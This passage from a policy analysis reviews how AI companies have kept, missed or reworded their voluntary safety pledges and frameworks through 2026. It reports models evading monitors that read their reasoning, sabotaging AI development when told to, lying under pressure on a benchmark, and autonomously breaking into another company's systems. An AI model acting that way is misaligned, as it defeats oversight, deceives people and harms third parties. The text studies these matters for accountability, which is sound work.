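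These figures measure disclosure more than conduct. The researchers counted only what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports. A company that did the work but published nothing about it scored zero, even though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. This matters most for security, since a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero on security may therefore have decent protections. Others build few models of their own and perhaps should never have signed that commitment.

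The result for bug bounties is harder to explain away, because a bounty works only if people know about it. Offering one requires no new science, only some money and a few people to read the reports. If half the companies still had no public bounty more than a year after promising one, most of those companies probably lacked the will more than the capacity.

Some of the high scores are misleading too. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that make neither passed automatically. The eight that make either averaged 84%. Where a commitment was vague, Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection charities, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

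The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. The July group included the four highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but also Inflection, which scored only 37%. The gap between the groups is weak evidence that promising early made companies act, because they signed only two months apart and both had more than 15 months to act. The researchers suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the first group's ordinary business.

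To tell whether a promise changed what a company did, one would need to know what the company was doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that, in future, companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they have done to fulfil it and whether they would have done it anyway. The White House set up no such reporting in 2023.

### What the frameworks let outsiders check

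It would be easier to tell whether companies keep their promises if the promises were more definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, most adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

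The researchers did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, whereas nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods. So they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best of the 12 companies on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best company on each criterion |
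|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, who objects, who audits) | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest for governance, which needs the fewest new methods. Other industries already know how to appoint a senior risk officer or set up an internal audit, yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a risk officer was also zero. Researchers are still developing methods for analysing risks, and even the best practices combined scored only 39% in that area. Companies may well lack the capacity to do much better on risk analysis, but that can't explain why so many leave out an internal audit.

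This evidence has a limit similar to the White House study's, because a company may have auditors and not mention them in its framework. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments and did not test whether the companies were following them.

The assessment found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about serious steps, including a pause in development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Most also promise to develop safeguards without specifying them, and several judge the risk from their own models by comparison with their rivals'. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. As a result, outsiders can't easily predict what a company will do, or decide afterwards whether it has kept its word.

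Anthropic has missed deadlines that other companies never set, so a simple count of broken promises would favour the companies with the vaguest commitments. The advice to promise only what a company can deliver has a similar problem, because a company can follow it by making promises that require almost nothing.

The researchers compared versions of the frameworks and found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They argue that outsiders will struggle to tell a sensible correction from a retreat unless a company publishes a list of its changes and the reasons for them.

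### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade what companies do as well as what their documents say. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of them answered. It grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much each indicator counted, and the institute averaged the grades.

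Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026 and now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its rivals do. One of the index's experts wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The experts also criticised OpenAI for allowing itself to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, and Google DeepMind for in effect cancelling the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

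The sceptics expected companies to amend their pledges like this. A company that weakens a pledge before it applies never has to break it. A tally of missed promises would therefore leave out all four changes, even though a pause is probably the most important thing any of the companies promised.

The index also contains some evidence that companies carry out their published commitments. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that most of the measures in their frameworks were fully in operation. The index describes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs, two years after the Seoul summit. But the institute found no sign that any of the nine companies had commissioned an independent review of the dangerous-capability tests on its flagship model. Several early frameworks had listed outside audits as a later step.

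The institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its experts share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The institute organised that statement, so it is partly grading companies on whether they agree with its own campaign. Mistral told Axios that the index also penalises developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to use.

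These biases are a good reason to put little trust in the difference between a C and a D+. They matter less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues had already noticed commitments weakening. The Future of Life Institute also admits a more basic weakness, which is that it can't verify what the companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true.

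### Four missed pledges

Individual cases show more clearly than the scores why companies miss their promises. The four below are well known but not a random sample. Outsiders can easily see that a document is late but can rarely see that a company has skipped a security measure. This may be partly why none of the four promises depended on a scientific breakthrough.

### OpenAI's computing power for superalignment

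In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. According to Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, the team aimed to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

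The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Kahn (2024) then reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received the promised share. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, although its total computing power never came close to 20%. These sources were anonymous, but Leike had complained openly about a shortage of computing power. In a statement quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, he also described a long disagreement with the leadership about "the company's core priorities".

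OpenAI did not immediately comment on the missing computing power, according to Quartz. It did explain the team's closure, saying it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm, Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. That may have been a reasonable way to organise the work, but it doesn't explain why the team had been short of computing power.

The pledge gave OpenAI four years to provide the computing power and did not require an even pace. If the company had secured 100 units by July 2023, it owed the team 20. An even pace would have meant five units a year, or about four by May 2024, but OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of them later. So the team's failure to reach 20% in ten months did not by itself break the promise. Refusing the team's requests and then closing the team with more than three years left is much harder to reconcile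 with it.

OpenAI's missed pledge is the clearest case of a company that lacked the will to keep its promise. It had promised a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, and the team was asking for more, so neither supply nor demand was the obstacle. Some of the chips may not have arrived yet, and OpenAI couldn't use the team's chips for its products or its next model, but it presumably considered this before making the promise.

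OpenAI could have kept this pledge from the first day, so the case also counts against the idea that companies will keep promises if they choose achievable ones. The pledge had no schedule, no published measure of progress and nobody outside the company who could check it. Publishing it didn't embarrass OpenAI into keeping it, because outsiders learned of the shortfall only after the team was gone. Without the team, nobody is in a position to claim the 20%.

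### Early access for the UK's safety institute

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. At the end of his AI summit that November, he announced a wider agreement with companies and other governments on testing models before release. Britain's new AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, was to do much of this work.

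Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had allowed the institute anything close to pre-release testing. The other companies gave different explanations. Jack Clark of Anthropic thought such testing was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, objected to companies having to go through separate procedures in every country.

How much the companies had promised is debatable. The November agreement was a statement by the summit's chair, not a contract, and it did not specify how long before release testers would get a model or how deeply they could examine it. A company could have given testers only an afternoon of access through a chat window and still said that it had cooperated.

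A lack of capacity was probably part of the problem. The institute was only a few months old, and both sides needed a secure way to share unreleased models. Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in June 2024, and OpenAI did the same with o1 later that year, which suggests that some of the delay was the time it took to make arrangements. But Google DeepMind had provided some access earlier, so its rivals could perhaps have moved faster if they had wanted to. Neither the companies nor the government published their negotiations, so it is unclear whether capacity or willingness mattered more. Clegg questioned whether Meta should have to share models before release at all, which is closer to unwillingness.

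By 2026 at least two companies routinely had their models tested early. The Future of Life Institute lists the British institute among those that tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. Access was still limited. OpenAI reported that outside testers had continuous access to a model for at most two to three weeks, and that testing finished only after its own staff had begun using the model widely.

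The index does not list the institute as a tester of the latest Google, Meta or xAI models it covers. These companies may still have given the institute access, since some government testers prefer to keep their findings private, and Google said in November 2025 that it had given the institute early access to Gemini 3. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a company is keeping this promise.

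### Google's late model card

In the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised to publish reports on significant new models, covering their limitations and the results of safety tests. Companies usually do this in a system card, which Google calls a model card.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card about three weeks after the release, which critics found thin, and later added more detail. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul AI summit. Google replied that it was keeping them.

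Google's explanation depends on calling the release "experimental". The White House promise covered public releases, and the public could use this model from the first day. The release exposed people to the same risks whatever Google called it. But the promise did not require the report to appear on the day of release, so Google could argue that it was slow but had not broken the promise.

If Google had already tested the model, it could have published something in March. It had published such documents before, and delaying an experimental release by three weeks would have been much less disruptive than a pause. Google probably did not want to hold up the model for a document. It would be more worrying if some of the tests were unfinished, because Google would then have released the model before it knew the results. The record does not show when Google completed the tests it later described.

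Outside experts need the information most when a model is new, before millions of people have used it and the company has started on the next one, although the three-week delay did no obvious harm. Google has since improved. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card in February 2026, as Gallagher reports, though critics dispute whether Google had followed its own rules for an update a week earlier. The Future of Life Institute rates Google's cards as slightly less detailed than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google refers readers who want more about its tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro to a report on the previous model.

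### xAI's late safety framework

Elon Musk's company xAI signed up at Seoul in May 2024, so its safety framework was due by February 2025. It published a draft that month, but Gallagher says the draft was mostly placeholders. xAI planned to replace it within three months but didn't publish the fuller version until August 2025, six months after the original deadline. Gallagher reports no explanation from xAI for the delay.

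xAI could probably have finished its framework on time if it had made this a priority, though it hasn't explained the delay, so nobody outside the company can be sure. Limited capacity is a possible explanation, since xAI was little more than a year old when it signed, and even in 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. But it was spending enormous sums on chips and data centres at the time, and could have hired people to write a framework. The standard was also low. Cohere, a much smaller company, published a framework that met the promise even though it scored only 8% in Stelling and colleagues' assessment.

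The extra months did not give xAI the means to carry out what it published. The new framework had some definite thresholds but did not specify who would decide what to do when a model crossed one, and the institute's experts called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They gave xAI a D for its framework and an F overall. In 2026, for the first time, xAI did not answer the institute's survey. Publishing late may lead to a better promise if the company uses the time to build what it needs, but there is little sign that xAI did so.

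Mistral and Z.ai, which made the same promise, still had no framework by June 2026. The experts found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the dangers a framework is meant to address, so unwillingness seems the more likely reason Mistral has none. Z.ai told the institute more about its work than the other Chinese companies did and has some safety measures, but it largely leaves extreme risks to the Chinese government.

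## Safety rules read narrowly or reworded at OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta

Critics accuse xAI, OpenAI and Google of reading their own safety rules narrowly between August 2025 and February 2026, when each had a model ready whose release the rules might have delayed. Some of the rules were much clearer than others, which affects how much benefit of the doubt each company deserves.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing autonomy test

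In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is rated High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by finding and exploiting important software flaws automatically.

Under the framework, OpenAI must then have strong security, protections against misuse before it releases the model to the public, and "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale use inside the company. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. If it were also a skilled hacker, it might sabotage OpenAI's research or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

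OpenAI had some protection against this, but not enough to meet that standard. In the model's system card, OpenAI says it monitors how its staff use the model, though not in real time, and admits that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use.

OpenAI maintained that it didn't need such a report. It said it had "recently realized" that its wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without a person directing them. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous enough to require the safeguards.

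But OpenAI also conceded that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy", so it relied on staff judgement and on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes command-line tasks. Ten months after publishing the rule, OpenAI could not properly measure long-range autonomy, although on its own reading the need for safeguards depended on it.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore California's SB 53. The group argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that anyone could rule out long-range autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw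 no ambiguity in the text. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, saw none either.

The critics' reading of the framework is the more natural one, because somebody who wanted to know what OpenAI had to do would look at the list of required safeguards, which contains no exception for less autonomous models. The text does give OpenAI some support. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the column that explains the risk, next to the column of required safeguards, and a separate table on long-range autonomy mentions a misalignment report as a "potential response" for models rated High. So OpenAI didn't invent the connection in 2026.

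OpenAI could also have accepted their reading and still used the model. Its framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one argument the company can make to show that it has dealt with the danger of misalignment. OpenAI could have made that argument in a safeguards report, which must describe the remaining risk and any notable gaps in the evidence. Instead, it treated the model's supposed lack of autonomy as a reason not to write the report.

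The evidence about the model was mixed. *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, supports OpenAI's position. The model completed none of the long, multi-stage attack scenarios and kept losing track between stages. In OpenAI's own simulated networks, however, it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on hard problems over tens of hours.

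Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that the model was better than earlier ones at sabotaging AI development when told to. It warned that such gains may weaken arguments that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities. OpenAI was making such an argument, though it also thought the model was unlikely to try to cause harm.

OpenAI's ambiguous wording may well have been an honest mistake of the kind early rules will often contain, and the company disclosed the problem itself. But it counts against OpenAI that it chose the more lenient reading after learning that the stricter one would cause it trouble, and that no outsider had a say. If it had corrected the text in mid-2025, before it had a model that the correction would help, critics would have had much less reason to suspect its motives.

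### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's framework commits the company to re-evaluating a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

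The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the tests of that model still applied. When the group asked again, Google added that "additional safety evaluations" had confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of an older one.

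This account comes from the group that made the complaint, which inferred its conclusion from the dates and the scores. A model can do much better on puzzles if it has more time to reason, so the higher score doesn't prove that Google had changed the underlying model. A puzzle score is also weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Google's first answer doesn't really address its own rule, which is about better performance, and the score nearly tripled. Google might argue that a new mode isn't a model update, but that distinction doesn't matter to someone who wants to misuse the system. "Material increase" is vague, and reasonable people could disagree about small updates, but it's hard to think of a sensible definition that would exclude this one.

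If Google did run the additional evaluations, it may have followed the testing rule and only failed to publish the results. That would be a much smaller fault, and Google could have corrected it by publishing them.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's rule had both a number and an existing test. MASK is a benchmark that checks whether a model will lie under pressure. Testers first find out what the model gives as the truth when asked neutrally, then see whether it contradicts this when a prompt gives it a reason to. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which, Gallagher writes, it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK.

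A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding.

This argument has some merit, because people rarely ask a coding assistant the kind of question in MASK, and a different test might predict its behaviour better. But xAI included the limit to guard against losing control of its models, and Gallagher points out that this danger is arguably greater with a model that acts on a computer than with one that only chats. xAI must also have nearly finished Grok Code Fast 1 when it published the rule, so it could have written in an exemption for coding models if it thought they needed one.

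This looks much more like evasion than OpenAI's case does, because xAI had the capacity to apply its rule. It ran the test and got a result far above the limit.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but also places it just below the 50% limit, which makes sense only if 49% is the share of dishonest answers. If xAI used 1,000 questions, chance alone could easily move the score by three points in either direction, so the result doesn't establish that the model's true rate of dishonesty was under half. No evidence has emerged that xAI adjusted the model to pass. The company's limit was lenient enough to allow a model that lies in nearly half of such tests.

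### OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

The rule that caused the trouble over GPT-5.3-Codex came from the second version of OpenAI's framework, which the company announced in April 2025 along with a log of the main changes. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had removed persuasion, a category that had covered mass manipulation and disinformation. OpenAI had decided to track only dangers that met five criteria, partly inspired by Meta's framework. One was that the harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company thought persuasion didn't meet the criteria and said it would handle that risk through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

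OpenAI also dropped its promise not to release a model with more than a "medium" risk. It may now release a model rated High if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The old limit also applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds. But the old framework required the remaining risk to be rated medium or lower on a scale, whereas the new one leaves OpenAI to judge what is sufficient. OpenAI explained that it had never really used the low and medium levels in practice. Experts were divided over the revision as a whole.

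OpenAI also moved long-range autonomy from the group of dangers it tracked most closely to a "research" group, saying it did not yet understand the threat well enough. Mowshowitz strongly objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that AI models were rapidly becoming autonomous and that OpenAI needed to track this at the top level. OpenAI promised to work on better measurements for the research group, but it still had no robust test for autonomy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

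The revision also contains an escape clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, under several conditions:

- it has rigorously confirmed what the rival has done
- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this

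These conditions are stricter than Karnofsky's one-sentence version. They are weaker than METR's because OpenAI would have to announce only that it was adjusting its safeguards, not that its work was no longer safe. The last condition also ties OpenAI's minimum standard to what a less careful rival does. If the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could have very few and still be more protective.

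*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) analyses which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses, and reaches the conclusion in its title. OpenAI's decision procedure supports that conclusion, because the company's leaders can reject the safeguards that its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, subject to oversight by a board committee. But a guarantee is a lot to expect of any voluntary policy, and one of OpenAI's rules did affect a major model in 2026.

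### The rule to halt development

OpenAI has a Critical level above High. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. It had not specified them in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

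The events of 2026 moved faster than the revision:

- **July:** OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. KQED called it one of the first publicly disclosed cases of leading models attacking another company on their own. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks.
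- **7 August:** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a different unreleased model, had reached Critical. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.
- **18 August:** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that its largest planned training run was on hold. The company also announced that it would revise the framework.
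- **28 August:** It restarted a large training run.
- **1 September:** In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.
- **3 September:** It released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI slowed development of Astra but did not halt it entirely, continuing smaller-scale work under tighter controls. A strict reader could call this another narrow reading, since the rule contains no exception for small experiments. OpenAI could answer that the rule applies only until the company has specified its safeguards, and that it was specifying them during those weeks. It could also point out that it did not formally rate Astra as Critical until 1 September.

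The second answer is correct on the wording but a little uncomfortable, because OpenAI announced the rating that would have required a halt in the same post that declared its safeguards sufficient. The strictest part of the rule therefore never took effect. Karnofsky had worried about this sort of pressure on risk assessments at Anthropic. In OpenAI's favour, it acted before the formal rating.

OpenAI reports that the slowdown caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, and as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing its own model over cyber concerns. The slowdown is better evidence that a published rule can restrain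 a company than anything in the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think and MASK.

It isn't clear how much the rule contributed to these improvements. After its models had broken into another company, OpenAI had strong reason to improve its security whatever its framework required. The incident also showed that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which a model could use tools.

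OpenAI still had to decide what "sufficiently minimize" meant. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning, at least when testers told it to try. The company released it anyway, partly because Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. That may have been a sound decision, but nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted it from the framework, because the framework set no standard for Critical safeguards that the results could be compared with.

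Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that much of the framework dated from 2023, when the thresholds were still hypothetical. A company that revises such rules after seeing a real model should be able to write better ones, but it will also know which rules would hurt its business.

### Who notices the changes

OpenAI itself announced its April 2025 and August 2026 revisions. The evidence that Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pause commitments comes from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. According to Axios, the reviewers described the changes at Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as "moving the goalposts".

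All four companies loosened their commitments to pause as their models became more capable. Any one of them might have found that it had set its threshold in the wrong place, so a change in wording doesn't reveal a company's motive. But if all the changes were honest corrections, we would expect some companies to have found that they should stop sooner. Competition explains the pattern better than independent drafting errors would.

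In April 2025, Adler complained that OpenAI's list of changes had left out a weaker rule on fine-tuning, which means giving a model extra training for a particular purpose. The 2023 framework had promised safety tests on fine-tuned versions of models. The new one mentions fine-tuning a model for tests only as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released", and OpenAI keeps the weights of most of its leading models private. The company may have had good reasons for the change, since such tests take time and outsiders can't freely retrain a model without its weights, but leaving it off the list made OpenAI look as if it had something to hide.

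The Midas Project publishes the changes and apparent violations it finds on a tracker called Watchtower. The group is a party to several of these disputes, which is a reason for some caution about its verdicts, but anyone can check a claim about altered wording by comparing the two versions.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI kept the wording of its rule and explained its narrower meaning in a note on page 29 of the system card, while the card's introduction said the company was "activating associated safeguards". Comparing versions of the rule would not have revealed the problem, and critics found the note because they read the whole document. With Deep Think, they had even less information and had to question a spokesperson.

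In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to cover its legal duties in California and Europe, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider internal practices. Someone who wants to know what the company has promised about a dangerous model now has to compare two policies, follow the changes to each, and check every system card for notes on what the rules mean.

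## Anthropic's pause pledge from 2023 to the delay of November 2026

When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, its safety framework contained a rule about halting development. Anthropic had no such rule when it announced on 30 November that it would start training its next generation of models at least six weeks late, because it had dropped its pause pledge nine months earlier. If a company can hold back without a pledge, perhaps the pledge was never worth much. That depends on what Anthropic had promised and what it gave up.

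### The 2023 pledge and its missing tiers

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, required the company to pause if its models were about to reach the next level of ability and it did not yet have adequate safeguards for them. The pledge was demanding because it covered training as well as release. A company that delays only a release can keep improving the model.

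Such a pledge works only if someone has defined "adequate". In 2023 Anthropic described the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In March 2025, version 2.1 of the policy listed some abilities that would require more than ASL-3 safeguards, such as substantially helping a state with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic reached ASL-3 that May. But as Williams and Freund point out, it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards themselves. It therefore kept only part of its promise as worded in 2023.

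When Anthropic replaced the policy, it said that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It had done something similar at ASL-3 in May 2025, when it narrowed the rule about insiders. For the higher tiers, it instead changed the policy openly, before its models reached them.

### Two escape clauses

The first policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote the policy's example, in which a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely soon unless somebody stopped it, and AI would help with the defence.

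Version 2 of the policy, in October 2024, made the exception much broader. It now applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards, even if the developer was not malicious and no catastrophe was near. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards on these grounds, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

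An ordinary competitor could have triggered this second clause. Karnofsky counted only three companies with relatively detailed frameworks at about that time, so almost any other company that caught up would probably have lacked equivalent safeguards. From then on, Anthropic was in effect promising to pause only while it was ahead or while its closest rivals were about as careful, which is when a pause would hurt a company least.

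However, Anthropic put the clause in a footnote and still described the overall policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections. Someone who skipped the footnotes would have thought the promise was much stronger than it was.

### What version 3 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares it with the policy it replaced, using Williams and Freund's analysis.

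| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Required if safeguards are not ready, unless the escape clause applies | Not required |
| Future safeguards | Start high, and may fall if rivals do less | Start lower, and rise if rivals do more or Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Security against state hackers | Anthropic's own commitment | Advice to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds | One threshold, set at the higher level |
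| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Chemical, biological |
| Regular assessment of overall risk | None | A Risk Report every three to six months |

The change in the default for future safeguards may matter as much as the loss of the pledge, because Anthropic now needs a reason to do more than its policy requires, whereas before it needed a reason to do less.

Anthropic also changed its thresholds for AI research at a time that suited the company. A model crossed the lower of the two old thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to develop an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but admitted that ruling out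 a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later.

Despite the doubt, Anthropic did at least part of the work that crossing the threshold would have required. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day. It stopped promising a full affirmative case, though the new policy recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" at the remaining threshold.

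Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation, along with a passage on cyber operations, which it had listed only as an ability under "active assessment". Williams and Freund suggest that the company may no longer have thought these dangers likely to become catastrophic. If so, that judgement looks wrong for cyber operations after what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July.

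The policy kept its ASL-3 protections and most of its internal governance. A Responsible Scaling Officer still oversees compliance, staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and a third party checks every year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. In February 2026 the company added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. It also promised to put significant effort into matching a rival's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and they would cost about the same.

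Williams and Freund think this last promise supports a race to the top. It also carries little risk for Anthropic, because it applies only after someone else has shown how to fulfil it at a reasonable cost. They also point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't meet its remaining unilateral commitments.

### Inside a Risk Report

Unlike a system card, which describes one model, a Risk Report has to cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that could pose significant additional risks. The company has to explain how its models' abilities, the ways people or models might cause harm, and its safeguards fit together, and why it decided to proceed.

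The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, builds its argument from eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and another is that severe misalignment unnoticed by Anthropic is very unlikely. A later claim is that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed and affected a model's behaviour generally. The chapter then lists reasons why the argument might fail, such as models recognising when they are being tested, and includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

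An argument like this is much easier to criticize than a bare statement that a model is safe, because critics can attack particular claims. But they see a redacted version. An outside expert has to review the report only if Anthropic has redacted it significantly and the model is "highly capable", which roughly means that it could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields. Williams and Freund call this a very high bar. Employees with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted report, which means many people could at least notice if the public version were misleading.

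Anthropic has gone further than the policy requires. It ran trial reviews before any of its models met the conditions for compulsory review. It also let METR read part of the August report without redactions, and METR's findings were important.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy three times in the three months after version 3.0. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic stated that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, even if the policy does not require it to. Anthropic had always had this freedom, but the statement reflects how the policy had changed, since the pause it once required was now optional.

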